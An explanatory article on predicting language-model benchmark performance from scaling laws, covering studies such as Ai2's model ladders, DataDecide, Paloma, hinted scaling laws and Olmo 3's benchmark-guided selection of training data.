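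The details of a test also affect whether scores follow a predictable curve. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across Gadre and colleagues' models and DataDecide, a set of small open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the DataDecide models improved along a clean curve, while the scores of Gadre and colleagues' models changed direction. The two teams used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options.

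BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed a trend among Gadre and colleagues' models but not among the DataDecide models, whose losses covered too narrow a range. A flat curve can therefore occur simply because the models' losses were too similar. It can also result from errors in the test. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some experiments had wrong answer labels for Social IQa, a test about social situations, and Lourie and colleagues excluded that test.

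### Why a multiple-choice score loses contact with loss

Many of these tasks are multiple-choice tests, whose scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to score.

A model gives each option a probability as a continuation of the question, out of all the text it could produce. The scoring program then discards all other text and rescales the options' probabilities so that they add up to one. It takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer and awards one point if that option is correct. In this invented example, a question has four options:

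| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each other wrong option | Loss on right option | Share of right option | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.9 | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 3.2 | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 67% | 1 |

The loss falls steadily, but the answer changes from right to wrong and back. With four options, the model always picks the right one if its share of the probability is above 50%, and never picks it if the share is below 25%. Between those limits, the loss on the right option isn't enough to determine whether the answer is right. If the right option has 40%, the model picks it when the three wrong options have 20% each, but not when one of them has all of the remaining 60%.

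Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this loss of predictability in five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's result and its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the science test that Meta used, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the right answer. After rescaling, that fell to 40% of questions, and converting shares into points lowered the correlations further. They found the same pattern on their other benchmarks. The Brier score, a smoother scoring rule, did not restore the correlations, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

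More compute tended to raise the probabilities of right and wrong options together. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that this variation does not cancel out over a whole test. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

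### Ai2's model ladder

Some whole-test scores have nevertheless been easy to forecast. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used it to forecast the scores of two of Ai2's OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models combined.

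They used Meta's two-step method but predicted the loss on the correct answers from model size and training tokens instead of compute alone. Forecasts for MMLU were off by 0.6 points for the smaller target model and 0.3 for the larger. For HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a short passage, the errors were 1.2 and 2.1 points. For ARC-Challenge, they were 10.4 and 11.1 points. The average error over eight tasks was about 4 points.

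A developer can partly anticipate which forecasts will fail. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each task fluctuated over the last ten saved versions of their largest ladder model. This fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in forecasting the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

They also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. When they used its true value, this loss predicted accuracy better than the other one, with an average error of 2.75% against 3.6%, but the loss itself was harder to forecast because its values span a very narrow range. On PIQA, a two-option test of practical knowledge, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. The wrong options help explain why multiple-choice scores are irregular, but taking them into account raised the error of the full MMLU forecast for the smaller target from 0.6 points to 9.0.

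Using ordinary loss on C4 cut the error for the smaller target model from 10.4 points to 0.9 on ARC-Challenge but raised it from 1.2 to 3.7 on HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues could see which measure suited which task because the large models already existed, but a developer forecasting a new run has to choose a measure beforehand.

### Going straight from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispensed with the intermediate loss. Working at Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

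−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score on a benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. OpenAI had used the same form for GPT-4's coding problems, but with an average of logarithms instead of the logarithm of an average. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled the score so that guessing counted as zero.

They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison across all twelve benchmarks, the formula's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the small runs well, but errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

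Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they tried to predict accuracy in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. The set-up probably explains the difference. They fitted seven constants per task to 16 finished models, and their targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants per task, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, and extrapolated less than sevenfold. Their result is good evidence for short extrapolations with a fixed recipe, but little evidence about a gap as large as the 3,800-fold one between Meta's scaling experiments and Llama 3.

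They also repeated the experiment with models trained only on C4. The formula still fitted scores on eight general tests, but the models were no better than chance at code and mathematics. A developer with only that curve would have had no trend to extrapolate for those two subjects, however much compute was available.

### A learned predictor

Lourie, Hu and Cho later worked with two colleagues to try to replace the fixed formula with a small neural network (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on the histories of 144 DataDecide training runs. The network predicts a run's later benchmark scores from its scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual validation tokens. Given the first 20% of a run, it forecast the other 80% with an average error of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks. This was 44% lower than the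 3.56-point average error of S-shaped curves, even though the researchers supplied the curves with the true future loss.

The network also worked on models unlike those in its training data, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. It picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves. About 90% of the reduction in error came from using a flexible predictor with the history of scores, and 10% came from the token probabilities.

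Of the 66 tasks, 57 are subjects of a single exam, MMLU, and the other nine are separate benchmarks. Weighting the published errors by this breakdown reproduces both averages. On MMLU, the S-shaped curves had an error of 3.57 points, barely better than the 3.87 from always predicting the average score in the training data. Much of the 44% improvement therefore comes from one exam on which the curves did poorly. The network also beat the curves on each of the other nine benchmarks, by a wide margin on HellaSwag (an error of 0.5 points against 4.0) and a narrow one on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to (1.5 against 1.7).

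### Tasks that small models cannot do

The results so far depend on small models scoring above chance, but small models often fail completely on *generative* tasks, in which a model has to write its own answer. None of Gadre and colleagues' 46 tasks was generative, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues point out, so the 39% does not cover such tasks.

One remedy is to let the model try many times. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues gave Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems, and did the same with problems from MATH, a harder test. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt per GSM8K problem, their fitted curve levelled off at a pass rate of about 14%, however large the training budget. With about a hundred attempts, it no longer levelled off.

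That ceiling is evidently specific to the Pythia models and their training text, since the largest of Marin's Delphi models scores 25.9% on GSM8K. Allowing many attempts also changes what is being forecast. One success in a hundred attempts is useful when a program can check the answers, such as by running tests on code, but not to someone who reads only the first reply.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution. The constants in this formula were stable even when estimated from models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, whereas the formula based on compute needed models with about a hundredth. Despite this stability, the final forecasts were no more accurate overall.

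A newer remedy is to give small models part of the solution. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models the opening of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and varied the amount. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that scored near zero without one. In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

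where C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the size of the hint, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the β's are fitted constants. A hint therefore has the same effect as extra compute. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 4, showing half the solution would be worth a hundredfold increase in compute. To forecast the ordinary score of a large model, the researchers fit the formula to small models with hints and then set H to zero.

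They tested this on the Delphi models with a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word of the answer. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23-operation model to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs a reference solution or a stronger model, so it is hard to apply to problems that nobody has solved.

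### What the selected tasks leave out

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reconciles the two sides by noting that benchmark forecasts are much noisier than loss forecasts, but accuracy often follows a simple curve when conditions such as the choice of tasks and runs are controlled. In the table, the gap is the target's compute divided by the compute of the largest run used to forecast it.

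| Forecast | Largest main target | Gap in compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | About 200 times | BoolQ and WinoGrande, as too noisy |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | Up to 6.7 times | Runs less than 5 points above guessing |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | 12 billion | About 100 times for a reliable forecast | All subjects except mathematics |
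| Hu and colleagues | 12 billion | 5 times, within one run | Tasks with written answers |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | 25 billion | 1,000 times | In the main comparison, tests on which every model in a family scored zero, or every model scored above it |

These exclusions are reasonable in research on forecasting methods, and they do not always make the results look better. When Bhagia and colleagues did forecast BoolQ for the smaller target, the error was only 1.8% of the true score, although the predicted loss was off by 11.4%. But none of the success rates, including the 39%, can be read as the chance that a developer's next task will be predictable. The 46 tasks behind the 39% are established tests, not a sample of what people use language models for.

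Some researchers deliberately choose tasks whose scores are predictable. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* describes a method that groups tasks by how their difficulty changes with scale, to build a "more stable and predictable task subset". Like Gadre and colleagues' average, such a subset is more useful for checking a large run than for deciding what the model should learn. It also favours tasks with clear answers and many questions.

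Efficient allocation seems more likely to crowd out evaluation by steering developers toward tasks whose scores behave most like loss than by leading them to ignore benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues note that developers often use HellaSwag to choose training recipes and data. HellaSwag was also the least noisy task in their study, and it involves choosing a likely continuation, which is close to what pretraining already rewards. A recipe that improves HellaSwag scores may do little for long programming jobs or medical advice, and even an accurate forecast of those scores would not reveal this.

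Developers can recover some of the lost coverage by writing larger tests. OpenBookQA, a science test that Bhagia and colleagues found hard to forecast, has 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions, which reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points.

For other tasks, the evidence has to come from the large run. Bhagia and colleagues mostly scored each answer option as separate text, because small models only guess when they see all the options and must reply with a letter. To forecast MMLU scores in the lettered format, they used results from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter run and the first quarter of the 13-billion-parameter run. The forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but by then Ai2 had chosen the models' size and training text.

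## How the choice of test text changes the best model size

Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model by predicting loss on an unpublished validation set. A different validation set might have led to a different size. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025). They followed the Llama 3 method closely and worked out the best size separately for two skills, recalling facts and writing code.

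### Larger models for facts, more text for code

Roberts and colleagues trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At each budget they looked for the size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of test questions, instead of on general text. The knowledge sets included trivia, the MMLU subjects that depend on knowing facts, and a reading test from which they removed the passages containing the answers, so that the model had to rely on memory. The code sets included HumanEval. The researchers treat code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

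They formed their hypothesis using nine of the sets and checked it on the other ten. The best model was larger and trained on less text than Meta's fitted line predicts for every knowledge set, and smaller and trained on more text for every code set.

The training mixture could have caused this difference, because about 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code. The team therefore varied the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, and trained 16 models on each mixture. Adding text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill, so the mixture explains part of the gap. But when the two skills had equal shares of relevant text, the best model size was still larger for knowledge. The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. A model can apply one rule of Python syntax to millions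 of programs but has to store each country's capital separately.

This check covered only the smallest budget, since repeating it at every budget would have taken well over 1,000 more models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some separate support. It uses skill levels estimated from the benchmark scores of several model families instead of pretraining loss, and also finds that the best split between parameters and tokens depends on the skill.

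### How weights on two skills move the best size

If a share w of the validation tokens tests knowledge and the rest test code, the overall loss is a weighted average:

L = w × L_knowledge + (1 − w) × L_code

At a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, a developer can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Let x be the model size in hundreds of millions of parameters, which leaves 10/x billion tokens. Suppose, with invented constants and exponents of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, that

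L_knowledge = E₁ + 0.6/√x + 0.4√x

L_code = E₂ + 0.4/√x + 0.5√x

The terms divided by √x are the loss from limited model size, and the terms multiplied by √x are the loss from limited training text. A curve of the form p/√x + q√x is lowest at x = p/q, so the best model size is 150 million parameters for knowledge and 80 million for code. For a mixed validation set, p and q are the weighted averages of the two skills' values.

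| Weight on knowledge | p | q | Best size (parameters) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 150 million | 6.7 billion |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 133 million | 7.5 billion |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 111 million | 9.0 billion |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 92 million | 10.9 billion |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80 million | 12.5 billion |

Raising the weight on knowledge from 20% to 80% increases the best model size by 45%, even though the models and their training text stay the same.

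The mistake raises the overall loss only slightly, even though the better model is 45% larger. A developer who gives knowledge 80% of the weight but picks the 92-million-parameter model over the 133-million-parameter one ends up with a reducible loss 1.8% above the best, which about 7% more compute would offset. The effect on each skill is larger. The smaller model's loss is 0.028 higher on knowledge and 0.027 lower on code, and offsetting the increase on knowledge alone would take about 12% more compute. With equal weights, these differences almost cancel, so the two models have practically the same average loss.

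Roberts and colleagues measured the real effect using validation sets sampled from FineWeb (web pages), FineWeb-Edu (its educational subset) and The Stack (code). At the smallest budget, the best model size differed between these sets by more than 30% with the default training mixture, and by almost 50% with some other mixtures. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still over 10%. In the example above, offsetting a 10% error in size would take only about 0.5% more compute. So for a large run, a poorly chosen validation set probably wastes little compute through its effect on model size.

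A validation set can do more harm when a developer uses it to choose the training text. As the team added code relative to factual documents, loss rose steadily on both FineWeb samples and fell steadily on The Stack, so a developer guided by FineWeb would keep removing code and one guided by The Stack would keep adding it. At about 2.1 times as much code as factual text, the two skills had the same best model size, but none of the three validation sets had its lowest loss near that mixture. The stakes are also higher when choosing the training text, because adding code lowered the loss on code tests by more than moving up to the next budget did with the default mixture.

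### Paloma and its 546 kinds of text

Real validation sets average over many more than two kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divided English text and code into 546 domains for *Paloma*, a benchmark from Ai2 and the University of Washington. The domains include Wikipedia articles about visual arts, posts from one Reddit forum, and programs in Java. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain in each test split, so that even small domains would give a usable measurement.

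They then trained six billion-parameter models with the same settings, each on a different public collection of text. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, the model trained on C4 got worse at predicting text from 65 domains, and the one trained on mC4, a related collection of web pages, got worse on 43. The mC4 model improved on a science forum but got worse on a dating advice forum, perhaps because filters had removed pages with sexual vocabulary from its training text. The other four models had only six cases of a domain getting worse between them. Even among those four, the most improved domain gained almost twice as fast as the least improved one in the median case.

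Making models larger helped more consistently. Across three Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, loss fell in every domain, though again about twice as fast in the domain that improved most as in the one that improved least. Magnusson and colleagues do not treat uneven progress as a fault in itself, because a model may improve slowly on text it already predicts well.

The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers and 14 on another collection of academic papers. The first figure is much worse than the model would get by assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. That collection contained a great deal of LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset formulas, so the gap reflects formatting more than the model's knowledge of science. A low loss on a domain is therefore weak evidence that the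 model can do what people in that domain value.

Common tokens also account for much of the average loss. In one analysis, 5% of the vocabulary contributed roughly half of the total. The 7-billion-parameter Pythia model had a lower perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter one in every domain, but the smaller model predicted some vocabulary items better. The share of such items ranged from 8.5% on popular websites to 32.1% on a collection of tweets.

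### Whether a lower loss means a better model

The strongest support for loss as a measure of ability comes from models that share their training text. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested saved versions from throughout training on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Models with the same perplexity had about the same average accuracy, regardless of size. Perplexity also predicted accuracy more consistently than model size or training compute did. In much smaller models, the single curve that Qin and colleagues found between loss and benchmark scores also held for each task separately.

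Xia and colleagues warn that the relation may be less clear for models with different training text or architectures, and that averaging can hide what happens on individual tasks. Results from the *Paloma* models, which did differ in training text, support this warning. No single source of validation text matched the rankings of the six models on all eight benchmarks. For HellaSwag, loss on C4 and loss on RedPajama had correlations of opposite sign, −0.77 and 0.94. Six models are too few to establish which text best predicts which task, and the benchmark rankings changed between saved versions of the models.

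Loss can also fail to separate training settings that are close together. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes scaling laws for the learning rate and batch size that its developers first fitted on held-out training documents. They tested the recommendation on 2 trillion tokens. Half the recommended batch size, with the learning rate adjusted to match, gave a slightly higher average score (64.44% against 63.98%). Of the 59 benchmarks, ten improved significantly and one got significantly worse, while chance alone would produce about three significant differences.

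The developers then checked how often validation loss and benchmark scores ranked models the same way. Agreement was 42% when they measured loss on held-out training documents, but 94% on a selected set of code and 87% on selected web pages. Selecting the sets may have inflated the last two figures. Even so, the original failure seems to come more from the choice of text than from using loss as a measure. The high agreement on code also makes OpenAI's practice of measuring loss on its own code seem less odd. But the developers needed benchmark scores to find out which validation text to trust, so their use of loss still depended on evaluating models on tasks.

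A more basic objection is that loss combines accuracy with confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, c. If its accuracy is a, its average loss is

L = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each confident mistake has a loss of 4.6. Choosing by loss would therefore mean choosing the less accurate model. At the same level of confidence, the second model would need an accuracy above 89.3% to have the lower loss.

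Whether this is a flaw depends on how the model is used. If people act on the stated probability, as a doctor weighing a diagnosis might, a model that assigns 99% probability to answers that are wrong 15% of the time is dangerous, and the loss should penalise it. If people see only the top answer, the more accurate model is better.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a broad class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, must make some mistakes that barely raise the loss. Their example is copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model confidently copies a sufficiently long string, it will miscopy some other string that differs in one digit. Changing one digit of such a long input hardly changes the model's output, so the model writes the original string again. This single error adds little to the average loss. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.999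 to each of 999 correct digits and 0.001 to the correct final digit, its average loss is 0.008, close to the minimum of zero, even though the copy is wrong.

The proof shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary use. To see how often loss picks the wrong model, the researchers trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so versions with lower loss tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was 0.31, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses. This is one artificial task, but the pattern fits the evidence from OPT, where training text and validation text came from the same source.

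### One measure for a growing population

Even a measure that tracks accuracy perfectly depends on users agreeing about what a good answer is. In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) argue that such agreement becomes less plausible as a model reaches more people. They point out that any metric reflects the people whose data went into it. As the evaluation data cover more people, they include more distinct groups, which can want incompatible things from a model. The chance that one metric misrepresents some group therefore rises with scale.

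The objection is that the test itself can measure the wrong thing, which goes further than finding that a system works less well for some groups on a fixed test. For instance, researchers in India found that measures of fairness developed in the West overlook caste. Breaking the scores down by the usual Western categories would not reveal that problem. Diaz and Madaio suggest computing separate scaling curves for different communities, with metrics that those communities help to choose.

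The paper offers no new experiment, and its title claims more than its argument supports. Loss can keep falling predictably while people disagree about how valuable a lower loss is, and adding a new group of users does not make the model worse for existing users. The argument does weaken the inference that a model with lower loss is better for everyone. It applies equally to a benchmark average, which also uses one definition of a good answer for all users.

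Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, address the narrower problem that averages can make forecasts wrong. They imagine a test of whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling, with some sentences in standard English and others in African-American Vernacular English. Suppose, with invented scores, that five models of increasing size get 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% and 100% on the first group and 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the second. If the groups are equally large, the average rises by 12.5 points at each of the first three steps, so a straight line predicts 75% for the fifth model. The actual average is 65%, because the score on the first group has already reached 100% and can't rise further. This limit is visible when the groups are scored separately.

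Real test questions are rarely labelled so neatly. Schellaert and colleagues therefore propose recording each model's features and its score on each test item. A second model learns from these records to predict the score on each item. To forecast how a planned model will perform, the developer enters its features, predicts its score on every item and then averages the predictions. Developers could also weight the same predictions differently for different users, which a forecast of the average alone does not allow.

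They demonstrated the idea only on synthetic data, where a neural network trained on seven imaginary systems correctly forecast three larger ones. They acknowledge that extrapolation is still difficult, especially where no earlier model has shown a change of trend. The method also needs existing test items, so it cannot help with an ability that nobody has tested.

### The case for a broad loss

A broad loss is easiest to defend when compared with a list of tasks, which also reflects somebody's choice of weights and usually covers much less. Developers can write wider lists, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, but each task takes effort to write and grade. Magnusson and colleagues point out that a loss needs only real text, which specialists in law or medicine could collect without knowing how language models work and researchers can refresh by collecting more.

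Loss measured on a broad range of text is also harder to overfit. A short round of training on practice problems raised the smallest Llama 3 model's GSM8K score, but if the developer keeps the validation text out of training, no step that takes as little compute would lower the loss on hundreds of unrelated domains.

Loss can also reflect abilities for which no test exists. One *Paloma* domain consists of programs in Max, a language for making music. The model trained on Falcon RefinedWeb, another collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 21,652 on these programs. A developer who looked only at standard benchmarks would probably miss this.

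But the developer would have to evaluate that domain separately. In a validation set sampled in proportion to text's frequency on the web, Max programs would carry almost no weight, so the model could fail on them completely without much effect on the average loss. A broad loss also measures only how well the model predicts existing text. It does not test whether the model can finish a day-long programming job or notice its own mistakes along the way, because the validation text supplies every preceding token, including those the model would have got wrong.

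## Olmo 3: choosing training data with a designed set of benchmarks

When Ai2 chose the training text for Olmo 3, it tested directly for abilities such as mathematics and answering medical questions. A developer who chooses text by average loss has to hope that better prediction also improves these abilities. Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released in late 2025. Ai2 published the training data, the code and saved versions of the models from every stage, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made its main decisions.

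Ai2 largely kept the architecture and settings of its previous generation, Olmo 2, and put much of its effort into the training data. It trained the smaller model on 5.9 trillion tokens (about 850 per parameter) and the larger on 5.5 trillion (about 170 per parameter), so both are overtrained.

### Tests that work on small models

Ettinger and colleagues wanted to compare training texts using models of at most 1 billion parameters, but models that small mostly score near chance on ordinary tests of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. They therefore built OlmoBaseEval, a set of 43 tasks, up from 11 for Olmo 2. They prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and programming.

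The researchers first grouped the benchmarks, because a single benchmark is a poor guide to whether, for example, adding code to the training text improves programming in general. They collected about 23,000 scores from 70 models by other developers and treated two benchmarks as similar if they ranked those models in a similar order. An algorithm merged the most similar benchmarks step by step. The researchers decided where it should stop and moved a few benchmarks by hand, for example to keep together all those that run code written by a model. The result was six groups: multiple-choice questions on scientific subjects, multiple-choice questions on other subjects, mostly short-answer questions, mathematics, programming, and filling gaps in code.

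For the smallest models, Olmo 3 replaced benchmark scores with a proxy metric, *bits per byte*. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives a 12-byte answer a probability of 1 in 4,096, the result is 12 bits divided by 12 bytes, or 1.0. If the probability rises to 1 in 64, the result falls to 0.5. The proxy registers this improvement even though the model would still rarely generate the correct answer and its ordinary score would stay near zero.

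Bits per byte is itself a loss, measured on text chosen because it contains answers to useful questions. Ettinger and colleagues used it for an "Easy" suite, which showed a trend even among models with 190 million parameters, and used ordinary scores in a "Main" suite for larger models. They report that the two suites rank models similarly.

The team also held back four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Nobody evaluated Olmo 3 on these before release, so the team could not have tuned the training data to them.

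### Measuring signal and noise

Some tests are too erratic to guide decisions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), also from Ai2, measures this with a ratio of signal to noise, which is high for a useful test. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by their mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of a single model's scores over its last few saved versions, divided by the mean of those scores.

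The scores in this example are invented:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores of five models | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 | 60.0, 60.5, 61.0, 61.5, 62.0 |
| Last five saved versions of one model | 40, 46, 43, 47, 44 | 60.8, 61.0, 61.2, 61.1, 60.9 |
| Signal | 8/44 = 0.182 | 2/61 = 0.033 |
| Noise | 2.74/44 = 0.062 | 0.158/61 = 0.0026 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Test B is the better guide because the differences it shows between models are larger relative to its noise. Neighbouring models differ by only half a point on test B, but that is about three standard deviations of the noise. On test A they differ by 2 points, which is less than one standard deviation.

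Scores also vary with the random seed and the order of the training data, and measuring this requires training the same model repeatedly. Heineman and colleagues did so with 20 models of a billion parameters and found that tests whose scores varied a lot between saved versions of a model also varied a lot between repeated runs. A developer can therefore estimate the noise from the saved versions of a single run.

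Ettinger and colleagues applied the method to the last 50 saved versions of a 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and to 10 outside models trained with similar compute. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between favouring yes and favouring no. They also removed CruxEval from the programming average because its noise would have overwhelmed the other scores. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict the input or output of a program, an ability they considered relevant and unlike anything else in the set.

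### How often a small comparison picks the better data

Even a precise test on small models doesn't help developers choose training text if the best text for a small model is the wrong one for a large model. Developers can rarely check this, because they train only one large model. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked it in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds. The datasets differed in their sources, in how strictly poor pages had been filtered out, and in how much duplicate text remained. The experiments produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

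Twenty-five datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues defined the better dataset as the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks across the three seeds. They then measured how often comparing smaller models' scores gave the same winner, and called this rate *decision accuracy*. Random guessing would get 50%. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models got about 80%. Because every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so each of these small runs took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

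They compared this simple ranking with eight scaling-law methods. With each method, they fitted a curve to the results of several small models for every dataset, extended it to a billion parameters and picked the dataset with the higher forecast. None of the methods led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute.

One reason is that an accurate forecast can still lead to a wrong choice. Suppose models trained on two datasets would score 50% and 51%. Forecasts of 51% and 50% are each off by one point, but they put the datasets in the wrong order. Fitting a curve also requires several training runs per dataset, while simple ranking can use the same compute to train one larger model on each.

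The ranking cannot show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, whereas better curves might. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The result is therefore limited to these eight methods and to models of up to a billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used more than a thousand times the compute of the largest models in the study.

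Decision accuracy also depended on the benchmark. Models with 0.001% of the target's compute ranked datasets consistently on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but consistent rankings on HellaSwag took far more compute. On BoolQ, the only models that ranked datasets appreciably better than chance were partly trained versions of the billion-parameter targets. Scoring models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, raised decision accuracy above 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, with 0.01% of the target's compute.

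On two mathematics benchmarks, however, the probabilities that small models gave to correct solutions hardly helped to predict which dataset would produce the more accurate large model. Decision accuracy passed 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues redefined the better dataset as the one whose large model gave correct solutions a higher probability.

The same issue affects a striking result in "Signal and Noise". On GSM8K, switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68% to 95%. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both model sizes, so the new figures show how well small models predict the large model's bits per byte, not whether it will solve the problems. DataDecide provides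 evidence that small models can predict this for programming, but its results suggest otherwise for mathematics.

The signal-to-noise ratio is still a useful guide to which tests to trust. Across benchmarks, its correlation with decision accuracy was 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone was informative. Heineman and colleagues also raised MMLU's decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points by keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios. Some of the discarded subjects were probably worth dropping, since half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a developer who adopted the shorter test would stop checking 41 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

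### One decision, from 30 million parameters to 32 billion

Ai2 had 9.3 trillion tokens to choose from, mostly from web pages. It sorted the web pages into 24 topics, such as politics, health and software development, and had to decide how much of each to include.

The team first trained a "swarm" of 120 models, about five times the number of topics. Each model had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens from a different random mixture of the topics. The team scored the models on the Easy suite and, for each task, fitted a formula that predicted bits per byte from the proportions of the mixture. It then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average over all tasks, allowing at most roughly four to seven repeats of any topic.

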